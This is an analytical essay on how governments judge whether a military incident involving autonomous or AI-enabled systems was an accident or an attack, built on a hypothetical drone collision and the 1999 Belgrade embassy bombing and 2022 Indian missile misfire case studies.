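# Accident or Attack: Ambiguity of Intent in Military Incidents Involving AI

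## How a state decides whether an incident was an accident

When one country's forces harm another's, the injured government has to judge whether anyone meant it. This has always been hard, because pilots stray over borders, soldiers fire without orders, and governments sometimes lie about both. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes it harder. Militaries are beginning to field ships, aircraft and software that choose some of their own actions, so a harmful act may have no human order behind it. Most academic work on the problem belongs to the study of how small clashes escalate into larger ones, and much of it concerns nuclear-armed rivals such as the United States and China. There is little evidence to draw on. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, lists accidents caused by AI among the possible routes to escalation, but adds that the use of AI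 in the nuclear domain is too recent to assess empirically.

Analysts reason from older cases and from hypothetical ones. Suppose an uncrewed patrol vessel is steering itself through a disputed strait at night, out of radio contact with the navy that owns it. It turns, speeds up and rams a patrol boat from the country on the opposite shore. Three sailors drown. Within an hour, the navy's defence ministry announces a malfunction and apologises. The other country's cabinet meets at dawn with a radar track and some shaky video from the boat. Its divers have not yet reached the wreck.

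### Five explanations for one collision

The ministry may be telling the truth, but "malfunction" can mean several things. *Steps toward AI governance*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, distinguishes between errors in an AI model that engineers can identify, errors that they cannot, and signals distorted by the natural world. The drone's vision software may have mistaken an unlit boat for a wave, or a solar storm may have thrown off the drone's positioning.

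The ministry may also be lying. Perhaps the owner's leadership wanted to scare foreign patrols out of the strait and prepared the apology before the drone sailed. AI makes it somewhat easier to pass off a deliberate act as a malfunction, because the excuse can sound technically credible. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) warns that a government could misuse real mathematical limits on what an algorithm can decide about ethics to excuse a violation as unfortunate but provably unavoidable.

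An unauthorised act would look the same from the patrol boat. A squadron commander, or a technician with a grudge, might have changed the drone's instructions without the leadership's permission. In that case the ministry's regret would be sincere, but its explanation would be wrong.

The incident may also be a third-party provocation, in which someone who wants the two countries to blame each other takes over the drone or deceives it. They could broadcast false satellite-navigation signals, or plant hidden behaviour in the drone's AI model before the navy took delivery. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, gives the example of a third party that attacks a state's nuclear command network under a false flag, so that the state thinks its main adversary is about to strike first. Strategists call this catalytic escalation.

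The supposed victim may also have manipulated the drone. Its navy might have lured the drone into the boat to create a grievance or to get hold of the wreck. More innocently, a crew on shore might have tried to stop the drone by jamming its sensors with noise, accidentally sent it the wrong way, and then delayed telling the cabinet.

These explanations can combine, and Johnson cautions that such categories overlap. For example, a false signal from an outsider might trigger a software flaw that the owner's engineers had missed, in which case the incident would involve both a provocation and a malfunction.

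### Who owned it, who tampered with it, who meant it

The cabinet has to answer three separate questions about the drone: who owned it, whether anyone tampered with it, and whether anyone intended the collision. The hull markings identify the owner by morning, but the same navy owns the drone under all five explanations, so knowing the owner doesn't rule any of them out. People easily confuse the three questions because the owner is usually identified first, which can seem to settle the other two.

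Attribution means establishing who caused an event, which is separate from whether they intended the result. The party responsible may not be the vessel's owner, and some weapons will leave no vessel to identify. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) write in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that an aggressor is deterred only if it thinks it might get caught, and that AI could produce weapons whose origins are very hard to trace or spread disinformation that hides the perpetrator. They do not claim that either has happened.

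Tampering is hard to rule out, even for the state that owns the system. Johnson writes in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare* that in 2011 malware infected the cockpit systems at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, from which American crews flew Predator and Reaper drones over the Middle East, and that analysts found it extremely difficult to detect. Those analysts had full access to the infected machines, while a foreign navy examining a wreck recovered from the sea has much less evidence.

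Even a firm finding on whether someone tampered with the drone would leave intent open. A finding of no tampering would be equally consistent with a malfunction and an attack. If the drone was hacked, it is less likely that the owner's leadership ordered an attack, but an insider could have done the hacking, or the government could have staged it to deny its own part.

### Accidental and inadvertent escalation

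An accident is a harmful event that no one in the responsible state's chain of command intended. An unauthorised act is a deliberate act by someone who lacked permission from the state's leadership. The state needs to respond to an accident with better engineering and to an unauthorised act with a court martial.

Whether the collision escalates depends on how the two governments see it. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 monograph by Forrest Morgan and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Because thresholds depend on what the participants consider significant, one side can cross one without noticing. In 1995, late in NATO's air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, planners used Tomahawk cruise missiles against an air-defence target only because the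 missiles suited the job. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders, who had not faced cruise missiles in that conflict before, saw their use as a major escalation.

Escalation is inadvertent when an intended act crosses a line that the actor did not see, and accidental when it results from an event that no one intended. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) draws much the same distinction and names technical malfunction, human error and incomplete control over military forces as sources of accidental escalation.

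The collision in the strait could lead to accidental or inadvertent escalation. Suppose the victim shells a naval base in reply. The escalation is accidental if a software fault made the drone turn. It is inadvertent if the drone correctly followed its owner's orders to push patrol boats aside, as the owner's crewed ships had done for years, and the owner did not realise that the victim regards a push from a drone as an armed attack.

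Authors use "accidental" and "inadvertent" differently, so two studies of "accidental escalation" may be about different events. Johnson counts unauthorised use as accidental, and the term "incomplete control", used by Horowitz and colleagues, seems to cover it too. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and a Berkeley research group, applies "inadvertent escalation" to cases where leaders or operators make a situation worse by using an AI system inappropriately.

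The historical record is less alarming than these terms suggest. Horowitz and colleagues know of no accidental war, and write that accidents have raised tensions on numerous occasions without leading to escalation. Lin-Greenberg (2024), in *Wars are not accidents*, argues that leaders often hold back when the stakes are high. His examples include the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane and the United States did not retaliate. Leaders can hold back without deciding whether an incident was intended, and the cabinet in the invented case has that option too. However, the great majority of past incidents involved forces under human command and leaders who had some time to think.

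### What changes when software is at the helm

Investigators of a conventional accident look for the part that failed, such as a jammed rudder, which the victim's engineers can physically examine. When a neural network misidentifies a boat, every component may have worked, with the error somewhere in the numerical values the network learned in training. Sacks (2023) writes in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* that engineers cannot analyse how such a system reaches its decisions, so they struggle to connect causes with effects or to predict how it will act in a specific situation.

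The behaviour also may not recur in a test. The model reacted to one particular mix of spray, darkness, radar clutter and nearby vessels. With slightly different inputs, the same software may steer around the boat every time. An uneventful test therefore proves very little, but a suspicious government may conclude from it that the fault never existed.

Johnson also notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare* that people seldom make the same mistake in the same way, whereas AI systems could conceivably all fail at once and keep failing. Simultaneous action is therefore weaker evidence of intent when a fleet shares its software. If six crewed ships rammed six patrol boats in one night, any naval officer would conclude that the collisions were planned, but six drones running copies of one model could do the same because of a shared fault.

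The biggest change with autonomous systems is that there may be no human order to trace. When a crewed warship rams another, somebody gave a helm order, and the two governments can argue about who told him to. *AI and International Stability* (2021), written by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, asks whether, if an autonomous system fires on a country's forces, that country should treat it as a signal from the other side's leaders or as an accident. Horowitz and Scharre concede that governments have never been sure an adversary's troops were doing what their leaders wanted. British and American soldiers fought the Battle of New Orleans after their governments had signed a peace treaty, because the news had not reached them.

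Autonomy creates many cases that are neither malfunctions nor ordered acts, because a system can follow its programming exactly and still do something its commander would never have wanted a human crew to do. A human captain can interpret an instruction to defend the national claim without starting a war, but the drone has only its rules, and whoever wrote them did not anticipate the circumstances of this night. The collision would still count as an accident under the definition above, since no one intended it, though the victim could fairly reply that somebody accepted the risk.

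A government can also deliberately accept the risk of an attack that no person orders. Sacks describes a naval blockade in which the defender puts its vessels in permanent autonomous mode and tries to warn the approaching side that they will attack anything that comes too close. No person gives the order when a vessel fires, but the vessel is carrying out government policy, so "no human ordered it" is a weaker defence than it sounds.

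This leaves the owner nearly as uncertain as the victim. According to the CNAS paper, operators of complex autonomous systems may not understand well enough what the system will do in certain situations, and they cannot call back a vessel that has no communications link. Shoker and colleagues find the same problem wherever people and machines share a decision. They cite the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing 290 civilians. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system first identified the airliner as a military aircraft, the captain was too aggressive, and the commander of a second American ship, who had correctly judged the plane to be civilian, kept quiet because he trusted Aegis more than himself. Even with the whole crew alive to testify, it was hard to divide the blame between the machine and the people involved.

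An honest ministry would have said that it did not yet know why the drone turned. The ministry was guessing when it announced a malfunction within the hour. The guess may have been correct, but a guilty government would have issued the same statement.

### How much an apology is worth

The cabinet cannot observe intent, so it has to weigh evidence. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence by how much more probable that evidence is under one explanation than under another. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies the starting odds by that ratio.

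For simplicity, suppose that only two explanations remain, a genuine accident and an attack that the owner's leadership ordered. In a quiet year, the cabinet starts out thinking that an attack is 10% likely, which is odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.111. The owner then apologises. Suppose that an innocent owner would apologise 90% of the time, and that a guilty one, which has almost as much reason to, would do so 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio of attack to accident is then 80/90, or about 0.89. Multiplying the odds by this ratio lowers them to about 0.099, so the probability of an attack falls only from 10% to about 9%.

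Suppose instead that the owner lets the victim's engineers read the drone's logs, its sensor data and the squadron's orders. An innocent owner might do this only 60% of the time, since many would rather keep their secrets. A guilty owner might do it 6% of the time. The ratio is now 0.1, so the 10% probability of guilt falls to about 1%.

In a crisis the starting point is different. If the two countries have been trading threats for weeks, the cabinet may begin at 50%.

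| What the owner does | Probability of an attack, starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Apologises | 9% | 47% |
| Opens its records | 1% | 9% |
| Does both | 1% | 8% |
| Refuses to open its records | 21% | 70% |

The row for doing both assumes that, for a given true explanation, an apology doesn't change the likelihood that the owner opens its records. The last row follows from the same figures. An innocent owner refuses 40% of the time and a guilty one 94%, a ratio of 2.35. Secrecy therefore harms an owner that did nothing wrong but wants to protect its sensor technology, and harms it most in a crisis. Opening the records in a crisis lowers the cabinet's estimate of the probability of an attack only to 9%, roughly what it was in the quiet year before the cabinet had any evidence.

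Political scientists call a step like opening the records a costly signal, meaning one that a state acting in bad faith would be less willing to take. Sacks borrows two kinds of costly signal from the political scientist James Fearon. Leaders can tie their hands by staking their credibility on a promised response, or sink costs in advance, for example by stationing troops abroad. Both ideas come from the study of threats, but reassurance works in a similar way. An innocent owner that opens its records gives up some secrets, and a guilty one also risks exposure, whereas either can apologize and lose very little.

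The percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The result also depends on the records being hard to fake. If a guilty owner could forge convincing logs, and so opened them 40% of the time, opening them in a crisis would lower the cabinet's estimate only from 50% to 40%. Rivals who expect to deal with each other for decades may be less willing to risk a lie, which would make opened logs stronger evidence of an accident. Treating the incident as either a malfunction or an attack is also a simplification. Genuine logs might show that the drone was receiving a false position, which would make a plain malfunction less likely without showing who sent the signal.

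Engineers need days or weeks to read a drone's logs, and a government that fears being hit again may not wait that long. The strategist Thomas Schelling, quoted in Johnson's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare*, observed that when speed is critical the victim of an accident or a false alarm "is under terrible pressure". In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system showed an incoming American nuclear attack. Stanislav Petrov, the watch officer, had no apology or records to help him judge the warning, but he correctly reported a system malfunction to his superiors. Horowitz worries that a future officer with too much confidence in an AI warning system would be less ready than Petrov to assume that the system had made an error.

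## The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

In May 1999 the United States was in much the same position as the drone's owner. It had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, called the bombing a mistake, and had to convince a Chinese government that had good reasons to doubt it. AI played no part, but both governments left an unusually full record of the American explanation and China's response.

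In the spring of 1999, NATO was bombing Yugoslavia over its repression in Kosovo. China opposed the campaign and had voted in the UN Security Council for an immediate halt. Around midnight on 7 May, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The blasts killed three people and injured at least 20 more.

### How the embassy became a target

The American account comes mainly from *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (Pickering, 1999) and *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (Tenet, 1999). Pickering was the envoy President Clinton sent to Beijing in June, and Tenet was the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). The CIA wanted to hit the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which bought equipment for the Yugoslav military. It knew the street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but guided bombs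 need coordinates. In mid-April an intelligence officer in Washington consulted three maps, from 1989, 1996 and 1997, but none marked the directorate.

The officer estimated the directorate's position from house numbers. Two hotels and the Serbian Socialist Party headquarters, about a mile to the east, had known addresses. The officer drew parallel lines from them to Bulevar Umetnosti and wrongly assumed that the numbers ran the same way on both streets. American soldiers learn this technique for rough navigation on land, and it gives only an approximate position. The building the officer identified was the Chinese embassy, some 300 metres from the directorate.

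Staff checked the chosen location against several databases for nearby embassies, hospitals, schools and churches. This should have exposed the mistake, but every database still had the Chinese embassy at its old site, four miles from the building it had moved to in 1996. American diplomats had visited the new building, and its address was in the phone book. NATO's planners also had a "no-hit list" of buildings to avoid, but the list was not independent of the target databases, so it had the old address too.

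Human reviewers also missed the error. CIA officials considered the proposal at three meetings, but nobody asked how the officer had found the building. The US military's European Command then compared the coordinates in the target file with those that mapping analysts had entered in a database, a check that Tenet called circular. Reviewers at the Pentagon concentrated on the target's military value and the danger to its neighbours. The deputy defence secretary, Hamre (1999), said in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999* that senior officers would have questioned the location if the file had described how it was found.

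One CIA officer who had no role in the strike doubted the target. He had heard about it by chance and remembered that the directorate was a block away. On 4 May he called a targeting officer in Naples, and that evening he found information that supported his memory. He then left for two days of training without passing it on. When he returned on 7 May, he learned that the building was on that night's list and called Naples again, but the bomber was already on its way. The officers in Naples later said they took him to mean that the building might not be the directorate's headquarters but was still a legitimate target. In Tenet's account, even this officer never suspected that it was an embassy.

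### What Washington offered

*U.S. Deeply Regrets Bombing of Chinese Embassy* (Cohen and Tenet, 1999), issued on 8 May on behalf of the Pentagon and the CIA, called the bombing an error. The secretary of state and the American ambassador in Beijing apologised the same day, and Clinton apologised publicly on 10 May. Defence Secretary William Cohen also blamed outdated maps that day. By June, Pickering was telling Chinese officials that a map error was only part of the cause, and he conceded that some early American statements had been "confused and contradictory". Because American officials had explained the bombing before they understood it, an honest correction looked like a change of story.

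Pickering's briefing in mid-June went well beyond an apology. He brought CIA and Pentagon officials, maps and a satellite photograph, and told a rival power in some detail how poorly the United States maintained its targeting data. Because this admission was embarrassing, it lent his account some credibility. But American officials had investigated their own government, and in his presentation Pickering did not offer to let Chinese investigators read the target file or question the officer who had picked the building. Staff of a congressional committee did review the original documents, but that probably did little to persuade Beijing.

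*Chinese Embassy Bombing in Belgrade* (Dumbaugh, 2000), a report for the US Congress, gives the sums and dates for compensation. On 30 July 1999 the United States agreed to pay $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and it paid on 25 August. On 16 December the two governments settled their property claims. The United States would seek $28 million from Congress for the embassy, and China would pay $2.87 million for American diplomatic buildings that protesters had damaged, provided that the American payment went through.

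In April 2000 the CIA fired one mid-level employee and disciplined six others, according to the Voice of America report *CIA-Embassy* (Swan, 2000). Pickering briefed the Chinese ambassador on 8 April. Two days later Beijing rejected the American explanation again and repeated its demand that Washington punish those responsible. The two governments could hardly have agreed on a penalty, because they disagreed about whether the bombing was negligent or deliberate. One dismissal and six lesser punishments are a plausible response to negligence, but a very light one for a deliberate attack on an embassy.

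### Why Beijing did not believe it

On 10 May China demanded an apology, a thorough investigation, a published report and severe punishment of the perpetrators. After Pickering's briefing it called the American explanations "anything but convincing", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Strong Protest by the Chinese Government Against The Bombing by the US-led*. State-run newspapers had already said that the United States was punishing China for its opposition to the war.

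China also argued that American weapons technology ruled out an accident (Los Angeles Times, 1999). This argument confuses the accuracy of the weapons with the accuracy of the targeting data. The five bombs were extremely accurate and struck the building whose coordinates the crew had received, as they would have whether those coordinates were chosen by mistake or on purpose. The failure lay in record-keeping, which Tenet described as low-visibility, unrewarding work that was often the first thing to be cut when resources were tight.

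Someone who did think the whole American system was that good could reasonably disbelieve that the bombing was an accident. Suppose a Chinese analyst believes that the United States would bomb an embassy deliberately in one air war out of 1,000 and by mistake in one out of 100. If an embassy is then bombed, the probability that the strike was deliberate is 1 in 11, or about 9%. If the analyst instead thinks American targeting is ten times more reliable, so that such a mistake happens in only one war out of 1,000, that probability rises to 50%. These figures are invented, but they show how a higher estimate of American skill makes a deliberate attack seem more likely, even if the analyst's opinion of American intentions stays the same. A navy that had advertised its drones as highly reliable would have the same trouble getting its apology in the strait believed.

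Hamre defended the targeting system by telling Congress that NATO forces had attacked more than 900 targets and that the embassy was the only one misidentified during target development. That statistic could increase suspicion, because the one error of this kind hit the embassy of a major power that opposed the war, and the building was also the only target in the campaign that the CIA had selected. But inexperience explains that coincidence at least as well as conspiracy does, since the CIA had never before put together and approved a target proposal on its own and had no written procedures for doing so. Some Americans also found the agency's explanation hard to believe, and Time's *How Spooks Botched Belgrade Bombing* called it "goofy".

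Beijing's public position is an imperfect guide to what its leaders believed, because a grievance can be useful in negotiations. In a statement published by the USC US-China Institute, an American official warned that anyone who expected China to win concessions on trade, Tibet or human rights from the crisis was "dangerously mistaken", which suggests that Washington thought someone might try to use it that way.

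### The claim that the strike was deliberate

In October 1999, *The Observer* in London and *Politiken* in Copenhagen reported that the United States had bombed the embassy on purpose. Their NATO military sources alleged that the embassy was transmitting radio signals for the Yugoslav army, according to *New York Times Reports on Embassy Bombing Investigation* by FAIR, an American media-watch group. A flight controller in Naples also told the reporters that his map of forbidden targets showed the embassy in the right place, which contradicts a central part of Pickering's account.

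The damage gave some support to the theory that the attack was deliberate. *Two Victims in U.S. Raid Reportedly Were Spies* (Schmitt, 1999) reports that, according to American officials and a Western diplomat, the bombs destroyed the embassy's intelligence-gathering centre and two of the three dead were intelligence officers. China says that all three were journalists. The target's value suggests a possible motive, but it is weaker evidence of a plan, because five 2,000-pound bombs on one compound were likely to destroy something sensitive wherever they fell.

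One reason to doubt that the strike was deliberate is that nearly all the newspapers' sources were anonymous. *The New York Times* sent a reporter to Europe for more than a month and found "no evidence" of a deliberate act. In These Times (2000) quotes this conclusion but argues that the *Times* article still conveys doubt about the official story. William Arkin, a columnist and former intelligence officer, blamed "some bonehead at the CIA" in Salon's *A "boneheaded" bombing* (2000). He suspected that the newspapers' sources had confused the embassy with the Hotel Yugoslavia across the street, where a Serbian paramilitary group was believed to have its command. FAIR's *New York Times on Chinese Embassy Bombing* objects that Arkin checked the story only with American officers, although the accusations came from Europeans.

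Two US documents not written for Chinese readers are also consistent with an accident. The White House's *Telcon with British Prime Minister Blair* (1999) records a secret call on 8 May in which Tony Blair remarks that "these things happen" and Clinton agrees. In a message to the agency's staff on 14 May, released by the CIA (1999), Tenet says that his own people misidentified the building. These private remarks are only slightly better evidence than a public apology, because Clinton was largely repeating what he had just told the press, and neither he nor Tenet would necessarily have known about a plot among lower-ranking officials.

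In a 2002 survey of 28 Chinese security experts, 16 thought the bombing was intentional, but 14 of those 16 did not suspect Clinton. They believed it was an unauthorised act, so Pickering's argument that Clinton had every reason to want good relations with China could not persuade them. Pickering also called a rogue plot inconceivable because the errors arose in three separate areas and some dated from 1997. He overstated this, since a conspirator would have needed to falsify only the location and could have relied on databases that were already wrong. But the conspirator would also have had to know about those old errors and trust every reviewer to miss them, and no one has produced evidence of such a person.

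The evidence better supports an accident. That explanation traces the strike to specific, embarrassing failures, while the claim that it was deliberate relies mostly on anonymous sources. However, Beijing had to rely on the US government, which it was accusing, for nearly all of the evidence that the strike was an accident.

### How contact resumed

Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the bombing, and again after an aircraft collision in 2001. Clinton reportedly tried several times to reach President Jiang Zemin, who was waiting for the Communist Party's top leaders to agree on a response. Tens of thousands of protesters surrounded the missions of the United States and other NATO countries in China, and state media did not publicise the American apologies until 11 May. Jiang finally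 took a call on 14 May. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese and U.S. Presidents Held Phone Conference* (2000), he said he had "noticed" Clinton's apology, which falls short of accepting it.

By then China had suspended high-level military exchanges and the human rights dialogue, and postponed talks on arms control and non-proliferation. It also stopped US Navy visits to Hong Kong and did not return to negotiations on joining the World Trade Organization. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, lists the bombing among the crises that led to a major reduction in dialogue between China and the United States.

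Diplomats kept meeting despite the dispute, at first about money. Both governments agreed that American bombs had destroyed the embassy, so they could put a price on the damage without settling why it had happened. Careful wording also helped, with Washington calling the $4.5 million a "voluntary humanitarian payment" to avoid admitting legal liability and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs calling it compensation. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Pays Victims in Embassy Bombing* (1999) noted that Beijing still called the American explanation "unconvincing" when the families' money arrived.

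The December settlement was based on the presumption that China would make no further demands for explanation, apology or punishment. China repeated these demands in April 2000, and American officials replied that the matter was closed. By June, when Secretary of State Madeleine Albright visited China, both sides were saying that relations had improved.

This recovery depended on the United States admitting early that it was responsible for the strike, which a state running a deniable operation would never do. The recovery did not end the suspicion that the strike was deliberate. In 2011, after a NATO attack in Pakistan, the Chinese general Ma Xiaotian asked American officials whether they had been using the wrong maps again.

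## The Indian missile that landed in Pakistan, 2022

Pakistan had to judge a similar claim in March 2022, when India said it had accidentally launched the missile that had crashed in Pakistan's Punjab province two days earlier. AI played no part in this case either, but both countries have nuclear weapons, and the missile was in the air for less than seven minutes. Pakistan also went further than China had after Belgrade by demanding to take part in the investigation.

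### The flight and the delay

The missile was a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile, which India fired on the evening of 9 March. Pakistan's military said its radars had tracked it from launch. According to the military's account, as reported by the Centre for Aerospace & Security Studies, a Pakistani think tank, the missile flew 70 to 80 km inside India, suddenly turned north-west towards the border, and then covered 124 km of Pakistan at 40,000 feet. The Institute of Strategic Studies Islamabad puts the flight at 6 minutes and 46 seconds, including 3 minutes and 46 seconds in Pakistani airspace. DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022) reports that the missile came down near the town of Mian Channu, where it damaged a wall in a residential area and hurt nobody.

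India said nothing in public for two days. Bloomberg News' *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022), which relies on unnamed sources, says that India did not use the hotline between the two armies' top commanders. Its air force was shutting down the missile systems to prevent further launches. This was a sensible first step, but Pakistan couldn't see it. Pakistan's military announced the crash on the evening of 10 March, and India admitted the launch the next day. In ThePrint's *Missile accidentally fired ‘during inspection’ at secret IAF base, Pakistan ‘didn’t track’*, Indian sources said that India had informed Pakistan long before Pakistan's announcement, but would not say when or at what level. Without those details, there is little reason to believe them over Bloomberg's sources, who said that Pakistan went public because it had heard no explanation.

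India and Pakistan have an agreement that, Bloomberg News reports, requires each to notify the other before ballistic missile flight tests and military exercises, but does not cover cruise missile tests. Including cruise missiles would not have helped here, because a government can give advance notice only of a launch it has planned. Pakistan needed a call within minutes of the unplanned launch, and India could have made it on the hotline, which went unused.

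### From "technical malfunction" to human error

In its first statement, on 11 March, India blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance and called the incident "deeply regrettable", according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). Four days later Defence Minister Rajnath Singh told Parliament that the missile had gone off during an inspection. He said India's missile system was very reliable and its safety procedures were of the highest order, according to Rediff's *India's missile system highly safe, secure* (2022). The Wire, an Indian news site, pointed out that he did not name the missile, the launch site or the service that fired it. Pakistan's military had said the missile was launched from Sirsa, Bloomberg's sources said Ambala, and ThePrint's sources said a secret base other than Sirsa.

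The explanation changed in August. The air force announced that three officers had caused the launch by not following standard procedures, and the government dismissed the officers.

Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from a lawsuit in which Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, one of the three officers, challenged his dismissal in the Delhi High Court. In his petition, which NDTV (2023) describes, he says that the launch happened during a simulation exercise and that the procedures then in force did not forbid live weapons in such exercises. The air force issued revised procedures on 25 April 2022, less than seven weeks after the launch. Sharma argues that headquarters made a policy mistake and hid it by blaming the squadron.

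The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024) quotes the air force's answer that the "combat connectors" still joined the live missiles to a junction box in the launch system. The air force says the crew knew this and failed to stop the launcher's commander from "committing an unsafe act of launching the Combat Missile". The vehicle is officially called a Mobile Autonomous Launcher, but "autonomous" means that it carries its own power and fire controls. Sharma replies that the procedures never made clear who had to disconnect the connectors after a health check, and that his commanding officer changed the exercise from one missile to three without telling him.

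These filings suggest that a crew practised a launch on missiles that were still connected. A BrahMos launch requires a selected target, several clearances, codes and a countdown, so ThePrint's sources were surprised that one could happen by mistake. A stray electrical fault would have had to get past all of these steps, but a crew rehearsing a launch would go through many of them on purpose. It is not clear from the published filings what the launcher's commander thought he was doing. The launch was an accident if he believed he was in a drill, but an unauthorised act if he knew the missile would fly and had no permission.

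"Technical malfunction" was therefore an incomplete explanation at best, and the correction looked like a change of story, as it had after Belgrade. The details made some people in Pakistan more suspicious. Kazmi, writing for a Pakistani strategic-studies institute, concludes from the court disclosures that it was "either an inadvertent or deliberate launch" and rules out an accident. The disagreement is partly about the word "accident", which Kazmi does not apply to events that result from carelessness. The term as used here includes such events, as long as nobody in the chain of command intended them.

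Sharma's lawsuit is some of the better evidence that India told the truth about intent. He has lost his career and accuses his superiors of a cover-up. If they had ordered the launch, saying so would be his best defence, yet he too calls it an accident. This isn't conclusive, since an engineering officer might not know about a secret order or be free to mention one. The Delhi High Court declined to suspend his dismissal. The case was still pending on 7 April 2025, and neither side had filed its written submissions (Delhi High Court, 2025).

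### Pakistan's questions and India's silence

On 12 March Pakistan's Foreign Office published seven questions, which the newspaper Dawn printed in full. The Foreign Office asked what safeguards India had against accidental launches, what type of missile this was, and how it had turned and entered Pakistan. It also asked why the missile had not destroyed itself in flight, whether India kept missiles ready to fire during routine maintenance, and why India had waited to say anything about the launch. The last question was whether India's armed forces or "some rogue elements" had been handling the missile. Pakistan's national security adviser, Moeed Yusuf, had already asked whether this was "an inadvertent launch or something more intentional".

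The same day, Pakistan summoned India's chargé d'affaires, its senior diplomat in Islamabad. According to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Indian official acceptance of “Accidental Firing” of Missile* (2022), officials told him that an internal inquiry was not sufficient because the missile had ended up in Pakistan, and demanded a joint one. India proceeded without Pakistan, and its court of inquiry examined 16 witnesses, according to Editorji's *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan* (2024). India seems never to have explicitly refused the joint inquiry. In *Pakistan rejects India’s purported closure of the incident* (2022), issued the day after the dismissals, Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs complained that India had failed to respond to the demand and had evaded the questions, and said that India must accept a joint probe if it had nothing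 to hide.

India had a strong reason to withhold details even if the firing was an accident. Scroll.in's *Accidental firing of missile into Pakistan caused loss of Rs 24 crore* describes an affidavit in which the government told the High Court that a court martial for the three officers would have been "inexpedient", partly because other countries wanted to know the practical details of the firing. The government kept the evidence out of its written reply on security grounds, but offered to show the judges the inquiry's proceedings. ThePrint's sources said that the missile had followed the course it would have taken in a war. If so, an honest answer to Pakistan's question about the turn would have revealed part of an Indian war plan. India's refusal to answer is therefore weak evidence that the firing was deliberate.

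The government was more open about the danger in court. Its lawyer, defending the dismissal in March 2023, said the misfire "could have led to a situation of war", according to The Wire (2023).

### Why Pakistan held back

Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because an initial assessment indicated that "something was amiss". Neither country's military commented on the claim. Even so, Pakistan's reasons for restraint are fairly easy to reconstruct.

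The missile came alone, damaged a wall in Mian Channu but nothing of military value, and did not explode. A government starting a war with a nuclear-armed neighbour would be very unlikely to begin this way. Pakistan could learn these facts from its own radar and the wreck, without trusting India. At the press conference on 10 March, before India had said anything in public, Pakistan's military spokesman called the missile "certainly unarmed" and said he was not attributing any intentions to India, according to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. China had no comparable evidence after the bombing of its embassy in Belgrade, because the information it most needed was in American files.

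Pakistan could not have known any of this while the missile was in the air. According to ThePrint's sources, it was a practice version, identical to an armed BrahMos except for the warhead, so Pakistan could not have told the two apart on radar. Kazmi describes the BrahMos as nuclear-capable. Christopher Clary, a political scientist interviewed by Bloomberg News, said that even if Pakistan's radars detected the missile, its forces had only minutes or seconds to coordinate a response. The short flight may have helped keep the peace, because the missile landed harmlessly before anyone could do much about it.

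Waiting after that did Pakistan very little harm, because no second missile came and its forces were as strong on 11 March as on 9 March. If more missiles had been on the way, Pakistan could have lost aircraft or command posts with each minute of delay, and the same doubts about the first missile would have been a weaker reason to wait.

The evidence against an attack was stronger than the evidence against a deliberate launch. A government that wanted to test Pakistan's air defences might also have sent a single unarmed missile. Indian sources soon told ThePrint that the flight showed Pakistan could neither track nor stop the missile. They may have been making the best of an embarrassment, and no evidence of a planned test has emerged. But Pakistan could choose its response without knowing whether the launch was a test or an accident, because neither justified firing a missile back.

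An accident with an AI system may be harder to recognise than the 2022 missile accident, because the system could be armed and several machines with the same fault may all act at once. India and Pakistan already have a less clear case. In 2026 General Anil Chauhan, India's former chief of defence staff, said that an Indian loitering munition had accidentally hit Pakistan's Kirana Hills during the fighting of May 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *Indian Drone Accidentally Hit Pakistan’s Kirana Hills During Operation Sindoor*. A loitering munition is a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. Chauhan said that this one was searching for radars, found none before its endurance ran out, and struck a hill. The hills are an important nuclear-related military site and the two countries were fighting at the time, so the strike could have looked like a deliberate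 warning shot.

### What a joint inquiry could have examined

In March 2022 the evidence was divided between Pakistan, which had the wreck, and India, which had the launcher, the crew and their orders. The wreck could have resolved at least one contradiction between accounts of the missile. ThePrint's sources said that it had no warhead because it was a practice round, Bloomberg's sources said that it had not armed itself because it never reached its destination, and the air force told the court that it was a combat missile.

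India held most of the evidence about intent. A fire-control computer can record who selected a target, who entered the codes, and whether the console was set to simulate a launch or carry one out. If the record had shown that the missile launched while the console was in simulation mode, there would have been few explanations other than an accident. Investigators could also have questioned the crew separately and compared their answers with the record.

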